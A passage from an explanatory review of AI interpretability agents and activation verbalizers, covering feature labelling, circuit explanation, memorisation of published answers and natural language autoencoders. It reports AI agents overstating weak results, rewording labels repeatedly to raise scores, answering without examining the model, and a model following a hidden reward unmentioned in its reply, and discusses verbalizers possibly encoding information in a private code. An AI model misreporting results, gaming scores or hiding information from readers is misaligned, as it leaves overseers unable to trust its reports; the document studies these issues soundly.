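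MAIA still needed human supervision. MIT CSAIL reports that it sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew conclusions from very little evidence. To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the hypotheses, to describe the highlighted regions. This may prevent a biased reading of the results, but not a biased choice of experiments. The prompt may have worsened the bias, because it instructs MAIA to update its hypotheses only when new images produce higher activations than earlier ones. Taken literally, this means MAIA should keep its hypothesis even if a bowtie fails to activate the supposed bowtie neuron.

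### InterpAgent and competing labels

InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built for language models, keeps several hypotheses in play. It runs its twelve predicted positives and twelve matched controls for each hypothesis and computes seven metrics. Three are versions of the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. Two more are a language model's ratings of how well the hypothesis fits the passages. The last two are statistical, a p-value and an effect size, and they compare the feature's activations directly:

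$$d = \frac{\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}}{s}$$

Here $\bar a^{+}$ is the average activation on the positives, $\bar a^{-}$ is the average on the controls, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The agent ranks the hypotheses on each metric and averages the ranks. It then looks at where the leading hypothesis did worst and proposes revisions.

In one case, the one-shot label described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology, but the feature fired no more on that label's positives than on its controls ($d = 0$). All four revised labels described the feature as responding to informal French, and the top-ranked one reached $d = 2.53$.

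The four revised labels were close paraphrases of one another, yet their effect sizes were 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72. The negative value means the feature fired more on the controls than on the text meant to activate it. The agent writes new inputs for every hypothesis, so most of this spread probably comes from the inputs rather than the wording. Twelve inputs of each kind seem too few to rank labels this similar.

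When two hypotheses with different meanings both score well and neither beats the other across the metrics, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as having several meanings. For one such feature, the labels were "coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research. Reporting both is better than forcing a choice, but the medical label did better with the judge model while the coding label had much stronger support from the activations ($d = 13.07$ against $0.99$). A tie may therefore mean that the feature has two meanings, or only that a weakly supported label sounds plausible.

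The headline win rates are poor evidence that refinement improves labels. A refined label came top on 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4, but each one-shot label was compared with four refined ones, so a refined label would come top 80% of the time if all five were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, refined labels came top on only 64% of features, which is below that baseline. The refined labels should also have had an advantage, because the same seven metrics guided the refinement and decided the winner.

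InterpAgent's method for finding features has better support. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on a small model of Python code in which other researchers had identified, by hand, four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. The method found two. Of the two it missed, one fires on both single and double quotes, so its activity could not distinguish the two categories in the search, and the other depends on a quantity the search did not measure.

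### DAFI and the two ends of a feature

DAFI, the agent introduced in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), writes three hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it makes the model more likely to produce, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Neither "cat feature" nor "cuteness feature" would describe both its trigger and its effect.

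Each hypothesis has its own test. For the input, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts, just outside the label, that should not. If $A$ is the share of the former that activate it and $B$ is the share of the latter that do not, the input score is

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

This average stays low unless both shares are high. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.2$, it is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

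To test the output hypothesis, DAFI strengthens the feature in contexts that activate it and records which tokens become more or less likely. The hypothesis gains credit for covering tokens that became more likely and loses credit for including tokens that became less likely. A judge model then rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5. Two researchers who rated 40 features without seeing the judge's scores agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions at least 92% of the time. If one hypothesis fails its test, DAFI can revise it and keep the evidence for the others.

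Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues compared the two meanings:

- In 29% they matched. One feature fired on construction materials and promoted "mortar" and "limestone".
- In 64% they differed but were related. A feature that fired on tourism promoted destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.
- In 7% there was no established connection. A feature that fired on "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst".

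The exact shares depend on what counts as the same meaning, which a language model helped to decide. Even so, a label based only on inputs will often omit what the feature does. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are output features, but they count only features that are better described by their outputs than by their inputs. The tourism feature might not qualify, because "tourism" describes its inputs well.

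Liu and colleagues also used DAFI's output descriptions to choose which features to steer with. Steering scores were 23% higher than with no selection, averaged across the different numbers of features they kept. An existing filter based on output scores did worse than no selection.

### Experiments against one-shot labels

Han and colleagues compared one-shot labels with an agent's labels on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 to write both. In one test, a language model wrote new sentences from each label, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature to at least half its known maximum. Averaged over models and layers, 59% of the sentences written from the agent's labels did so, compared with 30% for the one-shot labels. In the other test, a simulator used the labels to predict activations on held-out text. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations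 rose only from 0.64 with the one-shot labels to 0.71 with the agent's.

Those gains differ for two reasons. The agent spends its run writing sentences to activate the feature, so it has practised what the sentence-writing test measures. The test also favours narrow labels, because sentences written from a label that names a single word will reliably activate the feature, even if the feature also fires on many other words.

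Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the faults behind the 38% failure rate of Delphi's labels, but found no gain over Delphi. The agent could write positive and negative examples, matched pairs that differed in one respect, and edge cases meant to break its own hypothesis. It could also steer the model. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi and 67.6% for human experts. The agent and Delphi each had the best label on 13 features, and the experts had the best label on one.

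| Comparison | Measure | One-shot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues, hidden concepts | Picking the matching word | 0.89 | 0.89 with the same examples, 0.56 without |
| Han and colleagues, 120 features | New sentences that activate the feature | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Han and colleagues, 120 features | Correlation on held-out text | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Liu and colleagues, 100 features | Input score | 82.1% (before refinement) | 91.4% |
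| Parkhamchuk and Payne, 27 features | Average of three scores | 83.8% | 81.6% |

Haklay and colleagues made a similar comparison for the components of circuits, which raises problems of its own.

Among the SAE features, the agents gained most when the test used new text written to fit a label or to fall just outside it, and gained little when the scorer applied the label to existing text. This fits the chocolate example, since experiments mainly correct the boundary of a label. But the tests on which agents gain most also resemble the feedback they get while they work. DAFI, for example, refines its input hypothesis using the same kind of score that later measures the gain, and keeps the result of its best round, so some of its nine-point improvement may be luck with the test prompts.

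### Whether the agents or the scores are at fault

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean description. Their best scores did fall from 91.6% on features concentrated on a single token to 76.7% on the most diffuse ones. A ceiling could explain why the agent and Delphi scored about the same, but it cannot explain why the experts scored about 15 points lower than both. The experts may have scored lower because the scorer handles careful qualifications poorly.

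The agent's behaviour suggests that the scores were a large part of the problem. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then made 45 attempts to reword the label for a 2% higher score without investigating further. It rarely steered the model, because learning about a feature's effects could not raise its detection or fuzzing score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi, so the score was not rewarding what the experiments were supposed to add.

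The agent also had faults that a better score would not fix. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. It forgot early findings in runs that reached 350,000 tokens, though its labels improved when it could save notes and reread them before writing. It did better on some features where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns about television.

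Those runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent agents on the reverse task. Each agent received a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and had to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B. The agents wrote their own test texts, but the evaluation used texts they never saw, including hard negatives such as English passages about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating the concept from the other texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. Current agents can therefore find precise boundaries between a concept and similar texts, at least when they know the concept in advance. They still often misread their own measurements, as GPT-4 did three years earlier.

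The agents' features were much less effective for steering than the experts' features, with a best score of 31.5 against 57.8. However, the agents could only read activations during the search and had no tool for steering, while some of the experts' features came from a public list of steering presets. The gap is therefore better evidence that activations are a poor guide to a feature's effects than that agents are bad at causal experiments, although Tan and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the agents.

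A fairer comparison of labels would also use texts that neither method had seen, include hard negatives written by someone who had not read the labels, and score predictions about steering separately. None of the comparisons in the table did this. Until a comparison does, the evidence in favor of experiments is mostly corrections like "can't" and practical results like MAIA's choice of neurons in the dog classifier.

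Cost also limits how widely agents can run experiments. InterpAgent costs 34 times as much as a one-shot label, though still less than a cent per feature with GPT-4o mini. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,400 to $28,000 for a small SAE with 16,384 features. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that rerunning MAIA with a newer model cost $65 per 100 neurons in one vision model and $116 in another, and that 10% to 20% of the neurons had no description after the first attempt.

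*AnyBottle* (2026) points out that MAIA is impractical to run on thousands of features but feasible once a selection step has left only a handful. An agent investigating a strange behaviour could likewise run experiments only on a shortlist of features. It should choose that shortlist partly by which features are active during the behaviour, because searching one-shot labels alone would miss any relevant feature whose label is wrong.

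## Agents that explain circuits, and the problem of memorised answers

Few behaviours come from one neuron or feature. To explain how a model produces an answer, an agent has to work out what several components do and how they pass information to one another. Researchers call a set of components a circuit if it can still do a task when they switch off the rest of the model. They had explained a few circuits by hand before agents began doing this, so Haklay and colleagues could score an agent's explanations against published ones, but they found several reasons to distrust the scores.

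### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Their circuit consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. At token $t$, a head gives every token $s$ up to that point a weight $A_{ts}$, with the weights adding up to 1, and writes

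$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the activation at token $s$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head writes, and $W_{QK}$ determines the weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and "head 9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
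2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the last token, where it turns later heads away from both occurrences of "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Previous-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition in another way. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Backup name movers start copying only when an experimenter disables the regular ones. The circuit has 26 heads in all.

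To check a circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it and see whether the model still gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues replaced them with average activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information needed to answer. Their circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed their hardest test.

### One head at a time

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It receives one component, some example prompts and the token position to study. It has three main tools:

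- Attention patterns list the weights $A_{ts}$ for a head.
- The logit lens, from nostalgebraist's 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate activation, to see which next tokens that activation already favours.
- Activation patching tests whether the component affects the answer. The agent's instructions make patching compulsory, because the other two tools show only correlations.

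In the published run on head 9.9, the agent began with sentences about giving. The head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the person who was not the giver, and the logit lens showed that it promoted that person's name, often with a probability above 0.9. The agent proposed five hypotheses, including that the head identifies gift recipients, that it finds whoever is not acting, and that it favours names early in the sentence. The agent then tried verbs such as "talked to", swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head.

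The final report described a mechanism for identifying human recipients in social situations, but some of this describes the whole circuit rather than head 9.9. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads steer head 9.9's attention away from "John", and head 9.9 copies whichever name it then attends to. An agent that studies one head at a time can easily attribute the effects of earlier heads to the head it is studying.

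In its report, the agent also concluded that the head encodes structure rather than the identity of a name, which is hard to reconcile with the logit-lens readings. Wang and colleagues had passed names through the $W_{OV}$ of each name mover, and the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The agent also remarked that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments tested this.

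After the agent has described every component, a language model groups the components by function and names each group. Haklay and colleagues can then compare the descriptions and groups with the published ones.

### The marks on six published analyses

The six analyses cover four models and five tasks: the indirect-object task (which researchers had analysed in two models), choosing a later year, completing an acronym, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which box holds an object. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total. GPT-5 judged how well the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

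The agent appeared competitive with human experts, but its results were close to those of a one-shot baseline. Either the extra experiments added little, or the scoring method didn't measure what they added.

### Errors in the answer key

Grading an agent against a published explanation is only as reliable as that explanation. One disputed label is for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, which *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 cases and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent that described the head differently would have lost marks, even though its description might have been correct.

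Tigges and colleagues based the label on a head's average attention to the preceding token, and a head can have a high average for its model while often attending elsewhere. They acknowledged that score thresholds can be arbitrary, but they needed to apply the same thresholds to every checkpoint to see whether circuits stay stable during training. The label suited that purpose, which requires a less exact description of each head than grading an agent does.

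The box-tracking circuit has a larger problem. The published analysis lists 40 "value fetcher" heads, which should attend to the object in the box that the question asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of them, and one of the 40 did so in 2%. For five heads, the logit lens usually gave the highest probability to a wrong object from the prompt. The label therefore poorly describes many of the heads, although the group as a whole may still fetch the right value.

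A label can also be accurate for one task and miss the head's wider role. Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 in GPT-2 small a negative name mover and speculated that it helps the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. An agent that discovered this mechanism while studying the indirect-object task would have a better explanation than the answer key.

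Copy suppression also complicates the patching results that agents rely on. If an experimenter disables the name movers, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so the model recovers part of the lost score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's compensation in this setting to head 10.7 and one similar head. An agent that sees a small drop in score after disabling a component may therefore underestimate how much the model normally uses it.

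### The same answer with or without a test

The marks also don't reflect how an agent reached its answer. In the run on head 9.9, the agent wrote new sentences to find where its hypotheses failed, which the one-shot baseline could not do. The two still get the same mark if they produce the same description.

Khan and colleagues compared their own agent, which has to observe, hypothesise and test in that order, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had no set procedure. Both used the same language model, and each correctly identified the task in 76.7% of 31 circuits. But Claude Code ran a causal experiment in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model being studied. Those four answers, even where correct, provide no evidence about that model's internals.

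Reading the code and rerunning it can reveal such gaps. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that does this and applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by research agents and 10 by people. In 23.3% of the projects, the conclusions lacked sufficient justification.

One research agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit and reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. Its own code showed the circuit retaining −4.2% of the model's performance. A circuit that explained the behaviour would retain most of it (Tigges and colleagues required at least 80%). The negative number means that this circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

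### Reciting the circuit

Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the indirect-object circuit. They gave it the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no tools or web access, and asked it about the circuit. Claude listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number. It also named the correct previous-token and induction heads, but wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group.

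GPT-5, the judge, also recalled several of the heads and their roles, but it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic and said that head 10.7 suppresses the subject's name. In the published account, that head suppresses the correct answer. A judge that has memorised a circuit might favour explanations that match its memory, even where that memory is wrong.

This was not apparent from the agent's runs. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, although one from the one-shot system used "name mover". The explanations also contained errors, which would normally suggest that Claude had worked out the explanations itself. If the researchers had not asked directly, they could have mistaken the results for discoveries.

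An agent can also guess well without having seen the answer. When asked about the box-tracking circuit, Claude replied that it had no specific information, but suggested that early heads link objects to boxes, middle heads carry the information forward, and late heads retrieve the object. This is broadly what the published analysis found. Researchers have explained only a few circuits, and many of those circuits work by finding something earlier in the text and copying it.

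Memorisation also matters when an agent looks for a model's hidden goals. The agent cannot recite the answer for an unfamiliar model, because nobody has published it. But the literature describes only a few kinds of hidden goal, so an agent that knows them could propose a plausible one before running any experiment.

### Scrambling the evidence

If the agent were only reciting, corrupted tool results should not change its answers. Haklay and colleagues therefore mixed each result $r$ with a randomly permuted copy of itself, $\pi(r)$:

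$$r_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, r + \alpha\, \pi(r)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent receives the real result, and at $\alpha = 1$ it receives only the permuted one. The agent and the one-shot system were run on the indirect-object task at seven noise levels, three times each. Accuracy fell substantially only when $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7.

An example suggests why moderate noise might have so little effect. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over the roughly 50,000 remaining tokens. The permutation will almost certainly move the 0.9 to an unrelated token, such as "gravel".

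| Noise level $\alpha$ | "Mary" | "gravel" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0.90 |

At 0.5, and perhaps at 0.7, an agent that knows the sentence is about Mary and John can ignore "gravel" and still read the result correctly. Stable accuracy at these levels could therefore come from careful reading of the evidence or from memory, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge.

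The drop at high noise is more informative. The agent knew which layer and head it was studying, so it could have recalled the head's role and ignored the tools. Noise would not have affected purely recited answers, so the agent's answers evidently depended on the tools' results.

Memory could still have helped. A few readings might be enough to remind Claude of a role it already knows, and scrambling them would remove that reminder. Scrambled readings could also mislead an agent that would otherwise have recalled the right answer, because it is instructed to rely only on experimental results. So the test shows that evidence influenced the answers, but not that Claude could have found them without having read about the circuit. Testing that would require circuits Claude has never read about.

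### Circuits with no published answer

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 components. Each circuit starts as a short program, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler turns the program into a small transformer, and retraining then makes its weights look more like those of an ordinary model while keeping each step in a known component. The researchers left out two indirect-object circuits because an agent might remember the answers.

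The best language model identified the overall task for 83% of the circuits. Another model sorted 79% of the components correctly into five broad categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Scores for written descriptions of the components were lower, at most 0.59 out of 1. The description score matters more, because an agent can often infer the task from the examples but has to examine the model to learn what each component does.

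Experiments helped more clearly here than in Haklay and colleagues' study. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, task accuracy fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4 it fell by only three points, perhaps because nearly half of that model's code failed to run even in the full system. These results suggest that the earlier study may have understated the value of experiments somewhat because its circuits were familiar, although the two studies also used different agents and scoring methods.

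These small circuits may be a poor guide to ordinary models. Khan and colleagues also ran their agent on ten components of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B that a recent paper had linked to adding three numbers. The paper came out after the agents' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely.

| Language model running the agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
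| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small circuits, but in Llama it often saw in the logit lens that a component's output resembled the answer and concluded that the component caused the answer. Some of the ten Llama components were included because they look important in the logit lens but have little effect when an experimenter changes them. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's errors show that an agent with a good benchmark score can still make this mistake.

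### Swapping heads

For most circuits in real models, there is no answer key of either kind. Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs none. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they swap the matrices that decide where the heads attend, and in a separate run the matrices that decide what they write. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

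$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move after a swap. It is zero if they don't change. The researchers average over 40 examples, then use the distances to score the groups that an agent has proposed. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to the others in its own group and $b$ to those in the nearest other group, the silhouette score is

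$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means that the head fits its group well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. Averaged over all heads, the scores were:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
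| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, so the score detects some real structure. The agent also beat random grouping, but it beat the one-shot system on only two of the five circuits. Results varied a lot between runs. The score could help a researcher choose among them, because on four circuits the higher-scoring runs tended to agree better with the published groups. The exception was Pythia-160M, the model with the disputed head 2.6, where score and agreement were almost unrelated. Either errors in the published groups or a weakness in the score could explain this.

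Even the published groups score far below 1. Two heads may do the same job but read and write their signals in different directions, so swapping them would disrupt the model. Two heads with almost no influence would appear similar even if they did different jobs.

The score also applies only to the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would lose no points. It does not detect memorisation either. An agent that recited Wang and colleagues' groups for GPT-2 small would score 0.21, the same as the best one-shot run.

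## Translating activations into text

An agent that studies features or attention heads has to infer what the target is representing from many separate readings. A quicker method is to use a verbalizer, a language model that describes the target's activations in words. In the chocolate example, the agent could give the verbalizer the activation from the point where the target begins its omelette recipe and get back a paragraph that might mention chocolate or even reward models.

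A verbalizer can base its description on a language model's general knowledge instead of the activation, and the text is just as fluent when the activation doesn't support it.

### Activation oracles

The simplest verbalizers need no training. In Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, an experimenter inserts an activation into a prompt, and a language model (often a copy of the target model) completes the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that training works much better.

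Training a verbalizer requires activations whose content is already known. LatentQA, a dataset by Pan and colleagues, uses activations from conversations in which an early prompt determines what the model will do. In one example, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and later asks whether it has an idea to discuss. The verbalizer receives activations from this conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer is that the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics. Once the verbalizer has been trained on many such examples, a researcher can ask it new questions about new activations.

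Karvonen and colleagues called such models activation oracles and showed that they answer better if they are first trained on a more general task. In one such task, PastLens, the model receives an activation from ordinary text and learns to reproduce up to 50 of the tokens that came before it.

An oracle's training examples can only cover properties that researchers already know how to plant or identify. Nobody has activations labelled with the real hidden goals of ordinary models, so an oracle that answers a question about a goal is generalising from much simpler cases, such as a model that has agreed to talk about quantum mechanics.

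The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. Suppose an agent asks an oracle whether the target is adding chocolate to please a reward model. The oracle might answer "yes" because of what the activation contains, or because it recognises a recipe and the suggestion is plausible. A question that begins with "why" is no safer, because it presupposes a reason and prompts the oracle to supply one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues queried an oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an unrelated story about users choosing a memorable brand name.

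Their oracles' scores also moved by about 10% in either direction when they reworded the questions, for example from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to a question about whether ethical concern was the reason. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so a better training method might give steadier answers. An agent can check an oracle's answer by asking the same question about activations from unrelated conversations. If the oracle also reports a wish to please reward models when given activations from a weather report, its answer about the recipe is weak evidence.

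### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question and needs no activations of known content. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target:

- The activation verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$, usually a few short paragraphs.
- The activation reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces an estimate of the original activation, $\hat h$.

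If the estimate is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation. Training therefore minimises the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\hat h\|^2\right]$$

and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\bar h\|^2\right]}$$

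Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation goes in where the embedding of one token would normally be. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations more when they lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

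Neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor can do its job at the outset. A language model hasn't been trained to read one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This training gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

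During the warm start, an NLA learns to imitate the guesses of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was given the text but not the activation.

The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the writing in the explanations got steadily worse during training.

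NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates around 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and an agent has to choose which tokens to examine.

### Editing the explanation

Experimenters can test an explanation causally by editing it and using the reconstructor to turn the edited text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times.

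They changed every "rabbit" in the explanation to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, $\Delta$. Finally, they added that difference to the real activation at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

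Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made the model more likely to write about mice, whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at the last character of the code, and added the resulting vector there. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, even though the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number.

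That is good evidence that the vector changed something upstream of the choice of number. But the behaviour was sensitive to the size of the reward and to small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments are also better tests of the reconstructor than of the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor turns the difference between two texts into a vector with roughly the expected effect. An experimenter could have written both texts by hand, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the verbalizer found "reward" in the activation. The edit supports the explanation's main theme but leaves its other sentences untested.

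### True themes and invented details

Those other sentences are often false. The explanation of the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which does not appear in the prompt. This is a clear case of confabulation, and researchers can measure how often it happens because they have the input text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into separate claims, judge whether the text supported each one, and sort the claims by how specific they were. For a passage about Korean historical records, a claim about the theme might be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, one about an entity that it mentions a particular king, and one about a detail that it contains a particular quotation.

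| Kind of claim | Share that the text supported |
|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| Entity | 28% |
| Detail | 24% |

Even claims about the theme were wrong about a third of the time, though the false claims were rarely arbitrary. For one passage, the NLA's output included *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the dynasty that the passage did not mention. An agent is less likely to notice an error like this than a random one, because it fits everything else the agent knows about the passage.

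The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations have a lot in common, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten repetitions are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If a verbalizer tends to mention tests or deception whatever the activation, that theme will recur as well.

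The reconstructor provides a weaker check. Deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for an agent to judge whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming any finding by an independent method. Anthropic's researchers followed this approach when they traced Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data and studied the model's tendency to ignore a tool's wrong answer.

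### Good reconstructions from false statements

A high FVE is not a sign that the explanations are true, even though the reconstructor works from the text alone. A test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows why. Researchers trained one NLA with the usual warm start and another with a warm start on statements that Claude wrote to be related to each passage but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the passage.

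| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements almost caught up with the ordinary NLA at reconstructing activations, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

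One likely reason is that a few true words carry most of the information the reconstructor needs. Even when Claude invented everything else, it usually quoted the end of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the closing paragraphs of the explanations, which describe the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements can also carry information if the errors are consistent. If a verbalizer always described passages about dogs as passages about cats, the reconstructor could learn to map "cats" to dogs.

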